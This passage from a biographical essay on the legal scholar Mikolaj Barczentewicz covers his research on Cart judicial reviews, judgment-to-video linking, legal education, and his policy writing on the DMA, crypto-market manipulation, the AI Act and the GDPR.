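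He found that at least 71 claims lodged since 2016 had succeeded, not counting favourable settlements. He estimated that the true success rate for 2017 to 2019 was between 2.3% and 9.2%, and perhaps close to 7.6%. The 9.2% figure includes every claim that might have settled in the claimant's favour, while the 7.6% figure includes only the share that probably did.

The lower end of this range, 2.3%, is much more certain than the upper end, 7.6%. Judges let only 6–7% of *Cart* claims go ahead in those years, so the upper figure must include claims that ended before a judge ruled on permission, and the number of those that were victories is an estimate. But even the lower figure is more than ten times the panel's.

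He also compared *Cart* claims with other judicial reviews to assess the complaint that *Cart* claims were wasteful. Judges allowed 17–19% of other claims to go ahead, but those claims faced an easier test. Every year since 2014, judges had labelled a smaller share of *Cart* claims than of other claims "totally without merit". He roughly estimated that a third of other claims ended well for the claimant, mostly through settlement, so *Cart* claims succeeded less often. The success rates were close only if other claims were counted as successful when they won at a full hearing, and not when they settled.

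The result depends on what counts as success. The panel required evidence that the Upper Tribunal had later set aside the First-tier Tribunal's decision, and Barczentewicz accepted this definition once it included settlements. The asylum seeker would then count as successful even if she lost at a new hearing. His figure would satisfy someone who thought correcting a legal error was valuable in itself, but it would be too high for someone who cared only about final outcomes. Barczentewicz (2021) discusses this choice in the full study, *Cart challenges, empirical methods, and effectiveness of judicial review*, published in the *Modern Law Review*, as a normative question that better data cannot answer. He concludes that the government's claim of a disproportionate burden lacked an adequate empirical basis.

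In a companion article in the journal *Judicial Review*, Barczentewicz examined Upper Tribunal decisions from 2018 to 2020 to see what kinds of claim met the *Cart* test. He also found that High Court judges sometimes gave no reasons for letting a claim go ahead, which left the Upper Tribunal to guess what had gone wrong.

### Why Parliament abolished the claims anyway

The government also argued that Parliament had never intended the High Court to review the Upper Tribunal. Barczentewicz had "considerable sympathy" with this argument, which was consistent with his view in *Miller* that judges should pay closer attention to what Parliament assumed. He suggested that Parliament should write the *Cart* procedure into a statute, which would remove the constitutional objection and keep a safeguard whose purpose the government said it shared. The think tank Policy Exchange, whose Judicial Power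 Project had published his earlier work, instead argued in *How to Reform Judicial Review* (2021) that the government was right to reverse *Cart* by legislation.

By the time a House of Commons committee took evidence on the bill in November 2021, the debate had moved on from the 0.22% figure. In Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021), one speaker discusses a success rate of about 3.4%, calls it "significant but not huge", and says that Parliament has to decide how much injustice to accept when judges' time is short. Another, Dr Morgan, calls this a deeply political question and reminds the committee that a successful claim could mean something had gone badly wrong. The new figure fell within Barczentewicz's range, but a supporter of abolition could accept it and still think that judges' time was better used elsewhere.

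Parliament agreed with the government and passed the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, which added section 11A to the 2007 Act. Under that section, the Upper Tribunal's refusal of permission is final except in narrow circumstances, such as bad faith or a fundamental breach of natural justice. Monckton Chambers' *A failed attempt to resurrect Cart judicial reviews* (2023) describes the case of a woman who said that the First-tier Tribunal had recorded her oral evidence wrongly. The High Court gave her permission to bring a claim because both sides and the court had overlooked section 11A, but the claim then failed.

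Barczentewicz had corrected the government's evidence but had not changed its policy. Graham (2022), in *Empirical work in Judicial Review*, still used the *Cart* dispute to defend this kind of research. He argued that when a government justifies a reform with a number, researchers who check the number are engaging with the government on its own terms. That seems right, and the checking would have been much easier if the decisions had already been in a searchable database.

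### Linking judgments to hearing videos

Barczentewicz had already complained about access to British case law in March 2020, when he used House of Lords and Supreme Court judgments to show lawyers what data science could do with such texts. A year later he published a study of the gender of barristers appearing before the country's highest court, prompted by the television coverage of *Miller*, which had shown a nearly all-male courtroom. His next Supreme Court project also used recordings of the court's hearings.

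The recordings matter because the court does not normally publish the parties' written arguments, and its judgments only summarise them. But a hearing can last for days, and a reader who wants to know what counsel said about paragraph 40 of a judgment has to search for it by hand. Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Judgement Text to Court Hearing Videos*, built a tool that shows the judgment beside the video and jumps to the relevant moments. Barczentewicz was the third of its five authors. The team worked as follows:

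- **Material:** They took seven Supreme Court cases with 53 hours of video, transcribed the speech automatically, and divided each judgment into blocks of three numbered paragraphs.
- **First search:** They used a model from OpenAI to turn each passage into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings have similar lists, so the program could propose the likeliest parts of a hearing for each block.
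- **Human labels:** Law students marked 3,620 pairs of passages as linked or not linked. In a case with 50 blocks and 300 stretches of speech, checking every pair would have meant 15,000 decisions.
- **Extra examples:** A language model paraphrased the linked transcript passages in the manner of a British lawyer. With these and some mismatched pairs, the dataset grew to 7,248.
- **Fine-tuning:** They used the labelled pairs to calculate a matrix that adjusts the embeddings to legal material. OpenAI's model itself stayed as it was.

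The best version classified 85% of the test pairs correctly. It found 84% of the true links, and 85% of the links it proposed were correct. Fine-tuning contributed little. Embeddings without fine-tuning reached 83% accuracy with the same enlarged dataset and a measure of similarity between the two passages. A simple classifier without the extra examples reached 69%.

The 85% figure also calls for caution because the labels were uncertain. Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2025) report in *Employing AI for Better Access to Justice* that the students agreed on only 73% of pairs. The team also divided the pairs at random into training and test sets, so passages from the same case could appear in both. The tool might therefore do worse on cases that were not in the training set.

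The 2025 article covers the whole system, including a speech recogniser that the team adapted to British courtrooms. The standard Amazon service had transcribed "my lady" as "melody" and the insurance term "inherent vice" as "in your advice". On two test cases, the adapted version reduced the average share of wrong words from 12.3% to 11.6%. In a small trial, a legal expert took 15 hours to find ten links unaided but checked 220 proposed links in three hours with the tool. Checking links is easier than finding them, so the two speeds are not strictly comparable, but the tool probably does save time.

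The embeddings and paraphrases came from OpenAI models that the company has long since replaced. A team starting today would probably get better transcripts and links with much less labelling. The researchers demonstrated the tool to the Supreme Court and the National Archives, reported interest from legal technology companies, and applied for a patent, but they did not report that either institution had adopted it.

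Barczentewicz's part was mainly legal. The 2025 article credits Hadeel Saadany and Constantin Orăsan, specialists in language technology, with the idea, the method and the software, and lists him among three people responsible for validation. The "senior academic legal expert" on the team who checked a sample of the machine-written paraphrases was probably Barczentewicz, the only legal academic among the authors. Saadany and Orăsan had published an earlier account of the tool, *Automatic Linking of Judgements to UK Supreme Court Hearings*, without him.

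### What lawyers should learn, and what legal AI needs

Barczentewicz writes code but does not think most lawyers should learn to. In "Learn in code", a February 2020 article in the *Solicitors Journal*, he recommended coding only for some aspiring lawyers. He expected technology to matter more in legal practice but wrote that AI would not be replacing lawyers "anytime soon".

He developed the point in "Teaching technology to (future) lawyers" (*Erasmus Law Review*, 2021). The abstract compares four things a law school might teach: basic technological literacy, more advanced but general knowledge of technology, programming with quantitative methods, and a specialised subject such as cybersecurity. He thinks every lawyer should be able to use office and legal research software well, communicate safely online and handle numbers and information. He thinks law schools should teach programming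 only to students whose careers will directly require it, and he predicted that they would be a minority.

His own research is a fair test of this view. The *Cart* study needed someone who could program, but a lawyer with no coding skills could have caught the panel's mistake by asking which decisions the databases left out. AI models that write code have since further weakened the case for teaching every law student to program, but someone still has to ask what the data leaves out.

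In a chapter for *The LegalTech Book* (2020), Barczentewicz argued that lawyers and academics neglect the judgments that matter most as data for legal AI. Suppose a county court judge lets a landlord keep £200 of a deposit because of a stained carpet. The ruling sets no precedent, no professor will teach it, and few people outside the case will read it. But a tenant could use a program trained on thousands of such rulings to find out what courts usually decide. Barczentewicz compared such a model to an experienced lawyer's intuition and memory, and thought it could help in giving legal advice.

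The *Cart* research supports his point that routine decisions contain information that leading cases lack. It also shows a limit, since many disputes settle without a judgment. A model trained on judgments would therefore learn mostly from disputes that were fought to the end, and it would also learn the courts' habitual mistakes. Barczentewicz was aware of at least some of the difficulties with the data. He records in *Speaking* that he gave talks in 2019 on using AI to predict the outcomes of British public-law cases, and that he spoke in Amsterdam in 2022 about the practical limitations of research with court decisions.

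His teaching also moved toward technology. He used to teach EU law and public law at Surrey, and his later modules have included Law and Technology, and Privacy and Data Governance. He also teaches Ethics and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence, which his *Public law* page describes as a compulsory module on the university's MSc in AI, a degree in the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering. Although the module requires AI students to study some law, he does not think most law students should be required to learn programming.

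## Digital policy, ICLE and the route to AI regulation

Barczentewicz came to AI regulation through his work on security, privacy and online platforms. His *Public law* page lists an April 2019 article in the French newspaper *La Tribune* whose title means "5G reminds us of the importance of consumers' privacy". That October he gave a talk at Oxford on supply-chain security, which involves ensuring that nobody tampers with equipment before it reaches the buyer. According to the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' *Mikolaj Barczentewicz Discusses Policy Solutions to Supply Chain Security for Commercial Technology*, one of his examples was the US National Security Agency's interception and modification of Cisco equipment on its way to foreign customers. He argued that, by the same logic, China had the intention and capability to set up channels for espionage.

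In 2021, the year his *Cart* study appeared, he began to publish regularly on digital policy. In May he argued on Truth on the Market, ICLE's blog, that the Digital Markets Act (DMA), then a proposal, should not impose "radical interoperability", a sweeping duty on platforms to connect with rivals' services. In June he wrote a report on cybersecurity regulation for the Warsaw Enterprise Institute. He also wrote two reports that year on the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content, for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks. He had worked for a free-market think tank in Warsaw before he went to Oxford.

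"The Great Transatlantic Data Disruption" followed on 7 October 2021. Barczentewicz wrote it with Kristian Stout and Michael Mandel, according to his profile at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that published the report jointly with ICLE. The EU Court of Justice had struck down two successive arrangements under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States, in 2015 and July 2020, because US law gave Europeans too little protection from surveillance. Both rulings followed complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. In the abstract on the University of Surrey's page, the three co-authors warn of the cost if data can no longer cross the Atlantic, and link at least $333 billion of annual transatlantic sales to digitally enabled services. That figure shows how much trade was at risk but does not address the court's objection. Barczentewicz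 took up the legal side in 2023, in an ICLE brief on whether the third arrangement would survive in court.

### ICLE and his disclosed interests

ICLE uses economics to analyse the incentives a legal rule creates and whether its benefits exceed its costs. Geoffrey Manne founded the organisation and is its president, and it has more than eighty academic affiliates, according to its *About Us* page. ICLE's profile of Barczentewicz does not include the date he joined. His biography in a December 2021 paper does not mention ICLE, but in a later one he is both a senior lecturer at Surrey and a senior scholar at ICLE. Since he was an associate professor by 2024, he probably took the ICLE title between December 2021 and 2024. As a senior scholar, he writes policy briefs and blog posts and contributes to ICLE's submissions to governments.

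ICLE describes itself as privately funded, with support from affiliated institutions, individuals and "industry partners". It accepts no government grants, does no contract research, and says that its scholars choose their own subjects. Its statement does not name the industry partners or show whether they include companies regulated by the laws Barczentewicz writes about. According to his author page at Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, he has also consulted for unnamed companies with an interest in the DMA. These could be platforms that the DMA binds or rivals that benefit from it.

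His conclusions usually suit the large American platforms, and ICLE has gone further on their behalf. In comments to the US Trade Representative, included in its *Spotlight* (2025), ICLE asked the US government to list the DMA, the GDPR and the AI Act as significant trade barriers, though it advised against retaliatory tariffs. Barczentewicz may have had no part in writing the comments, but he has made a similar complaint about costs. In ICLE's *Mikolaj Barczentewicz on the Rising Costs of EU Tech Regulation*, he reported Amazon's statement that complying with the DMA had cost "multiple orders of magnitude" more than predicted. Amazon has a reason to stress its costs, and outsiders cannot easily check them. His funding and consulting matter more for a claim of this kind than for his readings of statutes, which anyone can compare with the text.

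### The Stanford fellowship and the Digital Markets Act

During his Stanford fellowship, from 2021 to 2023, Barczentewicz studied how European and American regulation of digital services would affect users' privacy and security. He published papers with Stanford on this subject in January 2022 and on transatlantic data transfers a year later. Most of his writing on the DMA develops an argument from this period, that requiring a service to open itself to rivals can also expose its users' data to people who should not have it.

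Search engines show how the problem arises. The DMA places special duties on seven very large companies, called gatekeepers. One duty requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people search for and which results they click, after anonymising any personal data. Rivals need this data because search engines improve by learning from many searches. But a search can identify the person who made it. If someone looks up her own surname, then a clinic in her village, then a rare disease, her neighbours could work out who she is even if Google removes her account number. Google could also withhold every unusual search, but that would make the data safer at the expense of its usefulness, because small rivals already see plenty of common searches and most lack the unusual ones.

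In a 2024 post on his author page, *The Archives*, Barczentewicz predicted a "tussle" between this duty and the GDPR. That conflict arose in April 2026, when the European Commission issued preliminary findings on how Google must share the data. In later posts there, he accuses the Commission of forcing Google to hand over search data while insisting that the data is no longer personal. He raises the same difficulty about AI assistants on phones. A rival's assistant needs similar access to the phone to compete with Google's, but a careless or dishonest developer would get that access too.

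The case for the DMA starts with a dominant company's incentive to exaggerate such risks, because "security" is a respectable ground for keeping competitors out. The Act's safeguards also require search data to be anonymised and let a gatekeeper take measures to protect a phone's operating system if they are strictly necessary and the company can justify them. In the US antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta also ordered the company to share some search data, and Barczentewicz acknowledged that this order and the DMA's data-sharing rule rest on a similar intuition about how search engines improve.

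Both sides accept that some sharing is risky and some refusals are pretexts, but they differ mainly on who should have to prove it. Barczentewicz thinks the Commission gives users' safety too little weight. One of his examples, from early 2025, is a pornographic app that reached iPhones in the EU after the DMA made Apple allow other app stores. The app is a fair example of Apple losing control over what people install, but it involved unwelcome content rather than the leaked data he mainly warns about.

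### Crypto-finance

In his project on crypto-finance, he asks similar questions about systems in which almost everything is public. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, anyone can usually see a trade while it waits for processing, and the operators who assemble transactions into blocks choose the order of those transactions. Suppose a trader offers to buy a token at about $100 and will accept any price up to $102. A bot detects the offer and buys first, raising the price. The trader then pays nearly $102, and the bot sells at once for a profit. This is called a "sandwich". Profits from this and other ways of ordering transactions came to about $600 million between 2020 and 2022.

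In "Blockchain Transaction Ordering as Market Manipulation" (2023), Barczentewicz and his co-authors asked whether profiting from the ordering of blockchain transactions breaks US law. In the abstract, they rejected the common view that all such profits are a kind of theft, since the legal risk depends on how each technique works. Sandwiching is among the riskier techniques. A court could treat it as manipulation if it focused on the abuse of privileged control over how the market operates, and the legal risk is greater if the victim sent the order privately and trusted the operator not to exploit it. They still doubted that a complete ban would be wise, because nobody knows its overall effects. A later paper on the EU's crypto-assets regulation found that these strategies may be hard to classify as market abuse under that regulation too.

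### What counts as AI

Barczentewicz moved from writing about platforms to writing about artificial intelligence because of the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and in December the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data, published a critique of its scope by Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), *More Than Meets The AI*. The draft defined an AI system as software that produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by people, and that was developed with a technique on an attached list. The list covered machine learning, but also "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" and statistical methods. Barczentewicz and Mueller thought that almost all software produced such outputs and that most software was developed with a listed technique.

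They gave five examples of simple tools that they believed would face the Act's strictest, "high-risk" rules:

- A school's Excel macro that checks whether an applicant's postcode is in the catchment area.
- A recruitment website that warns applicants who lack a legally required licence.
- A bank's tool that helps call-centre staff find a customer's files.
- A government chatbot that uses a fixed decision tree to point people to the right service.
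- A city's road-pricing system, built on a regression model.

To use a macro that compares two columns, the school would have needed a risk-management system, automatic logs, human oversight and a formal conformity assessment. Mueller had earlier estimated that a company without a quality-management system might have to spend up to €400,000 on one. The school and recruitment examples are convincing, because the draft did treat admissions and hiring as high-risk. The bank example is much weaker, because the draft's high-risk entry for banking covered assessing people's creditworthiness, which a tool for finding files does not do.

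Barczentewicz and Mueller proposed two ways to narrow the definition of AI. The first was to limit it to machine learning whose workings people cannot understand, though they admitted that this would penalise reliable systems that are hard to explain. The second was to define AI by what a system can do, without listing techniques.

The Act the EU adopted in 2024 is closer to the second option. It drops the list and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce its outputs. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The postcode macro and the licence warning would fall outside this definition, while a road-pricing model that had learned from traffic data might fall inside it. The new wording also left room for doubt. The Commission was still collecting examples of what counts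 as AI shortly before the definition took effect in February 2025, according to a consultation paper available from ECNL (2025), a civil-society legal centre. The EU has since postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products.

### Will privacy law stop AI?

Barczentewicz's later work on AI is mostly about the GDPR, which already applied to AI developers while the AI Act was still a draft. A company that trains a language model on web pages collects information about millions of people, and it needs a legal ground under the GDPR to use that information. It cannot realistically ask everyone for consent, so it usually relies on "legitimate interests". To do so, it must have a lawful aim, need the data for that aim, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such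 as information about a person's health or religion, and web pages contain a lot of it.

Barczentewicz gave a talk called "Will EU Privacy Law Stop AI?" in Kraków in 2024 and a similar one in Southampton in 2025. For a 2025 talk at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he described the dispute as one between "prohibitionist" and "pro-innovation" approaches. Under the prohibitionist approach, a developer that cannot keep sensitive data out of its training material, or correct every false statement its model makes about a person, breaks the law and must stop. Under the pro-innovation approach, the developer may go ahead if it takes reasonable precautions and the benefits justify the remaining risk. In *Should the GDPR Prohibit AI?* (2024), written after a meeting of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national privacy regulators, he reported that some activists favoured readings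 of the GDPR that would in effect ban certain AI research and products. According to ICLE's summary, millions of Europeans already used some of these products every day.

"Prohibitionist" is Barczentewicz's word, and the people he means would probably say that they are only applying the statute. Privacy International's *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* argues that the legitimate-interests test is hard to apply to AI models because they are so general. The test weighs a particular aim against its effect on people, but the developer of a general model does not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to screen tenants. Privacy International also calls the scraping of web pages "invisible processing", since people cannot object to something they do not know about. Not knowing the uses is a serious problem for the pro-innovation reading, which depends on weighing benefits that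 nobody can yet list, though the prohibitionist reading is also flawed because it would forbid a great deal of harmless use to prevent some that is harmful.

The EDPB gave its opinion in December 2024 and left much of the question to national regulators. Barczentewicz blamed the way the EU has organised enforcement. In *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, he suggested giving the decisions to politically accountable officials, or reserving strong powers for regulators who must also consider economic growth and free speech. *AI at Risk in the EU* (2025), a journal article, likewise blames the GDPR's implementation for holding back European AI. But Barczentewicz has not kept to this view. He wrote in *A serious target for improving EU regulation* that the GDPR's key provisions "aren't the problem", but in the later post *GDPR reform* he liked the idea of removing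 the requirement of a legal ground, which is one of the law's central rules and not a matter of enforcement.

He got a chance to press for changes to the text in late 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests. Another would conditionally excuse sensitive data that ends up in training material by accident. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), he described how a draft that circulated among national governments in May dropped the first amendment from the binding text and narrowed the second. Developers would have to try to avoid sensitive data and delete what they found, or shield it if deletion was impossible. The draft also removed an unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered the public in exchange. His main complaint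 was that the draft gave the EDPB more power to interpret the law.

The package would also change what counts as personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with numbers and sends the records to a laboratory that cannot identify the patients. Barczentewicz wants the law to treat the records as personal data only for the hospital, which can still identify them. NOYB, Schrems's organisation, objects that companies would split up their work so that most of them handled only numbered records. In *Leaked GDPR reform*, Barczentewicz considers this objection and does not see the problem. NOYB has a point, though, because a company can use a detailed profile to set someone's prices or choose their adverts without knowing their name.

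His position also seems to conflict with his criticism of the DMA, since a rival search engine might be equally unable to identify the people behind Google's data. He can answer that searches often contain names, so the rival could identify some of these people. The two views are consistent on that basis, although both suit Google.

By July 2026 he was more hopeful. In *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse* (2026), he reported that Ireland, which had taken over chairing the governments' negotiations, had reopened the AI provisions. The EDPB had also accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. He thought the exception for sensitive training data might have the most immediate effect of the reforms, because no filter can remove all such data in advance. He did not expect the European Parliament to settle its position before February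 2027.

Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses, AI and the Amish* quotes Schrems calling the package the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects more specifically that the Commission presented substantive changes as technical ones and never fully assessed their effects. Barczentewicz cannot easily dismiss this objection, because he had faulted the British government for abolishing *Cart* claims on poor evidence and gave a talk in 2022 on "proportionality-washing" in EU technology laws.

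### Europe's dependence on American AI

In 2026 he also began to write about whether Europe can get access to the best AI. On 12 June a US export-control directive forced Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all users outside the United States from its two most advanced models. Nine days earlier the Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* describes the proposal as largely an attempt to end American cloud companies' dominance in Europe. The Act would set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. Foreign-controlled companies could not reach the highest level, and could reach the second-highest only if the Commission had recognised their home country.

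Barczentewicz argues in ICLE's *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack* that none of this would have helped on 12 June, because Europeans lost the models, which no rule about who owns a data centre can replace. He thinks Europe is unlikely to build equally good models soon and should instead host enough of the data centres American companies depend on that cutting Europe off would hurt those companies too. For sensitive work, he would let companies from allied countries compete if they met strict technical conditions, such as leaving the encryption keys with the customer. ICLE's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds* adds that more computing capacity would also help Europe run "good enough" models of its own.

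EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure, rejects this kind of bargain. It objects to "carpeting Europe with compute we do not own or control", in a reply to other writers with similar ideas. The objection is strongest in a crisis, when Europe could cut the power to an American data centre but would lose the service as well, and the US government might judge that it could bear the loss for longer. Barczentewicz's plan works only if American companies come to rely on European sites for a large share of their computing. His line between allies and adversaries is also less clear than it looks, because in his 2019 talk on supply chains, the country that had tampered with its customers' equipment was the United States.

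His newest post on AI, "The Care and Feeding of a European AI Unicorn", is about the companies that Europe might build itself. He cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which found that 147 startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 reached a value of $1 billion, and that 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Barczentewicz concludes that Europe is good at starting such companies but poor at keeping them. In his brief, he had already proposed deeper capital markets and lower taxes on employees' shares, neither of which would change the GDPR or the AI Act.
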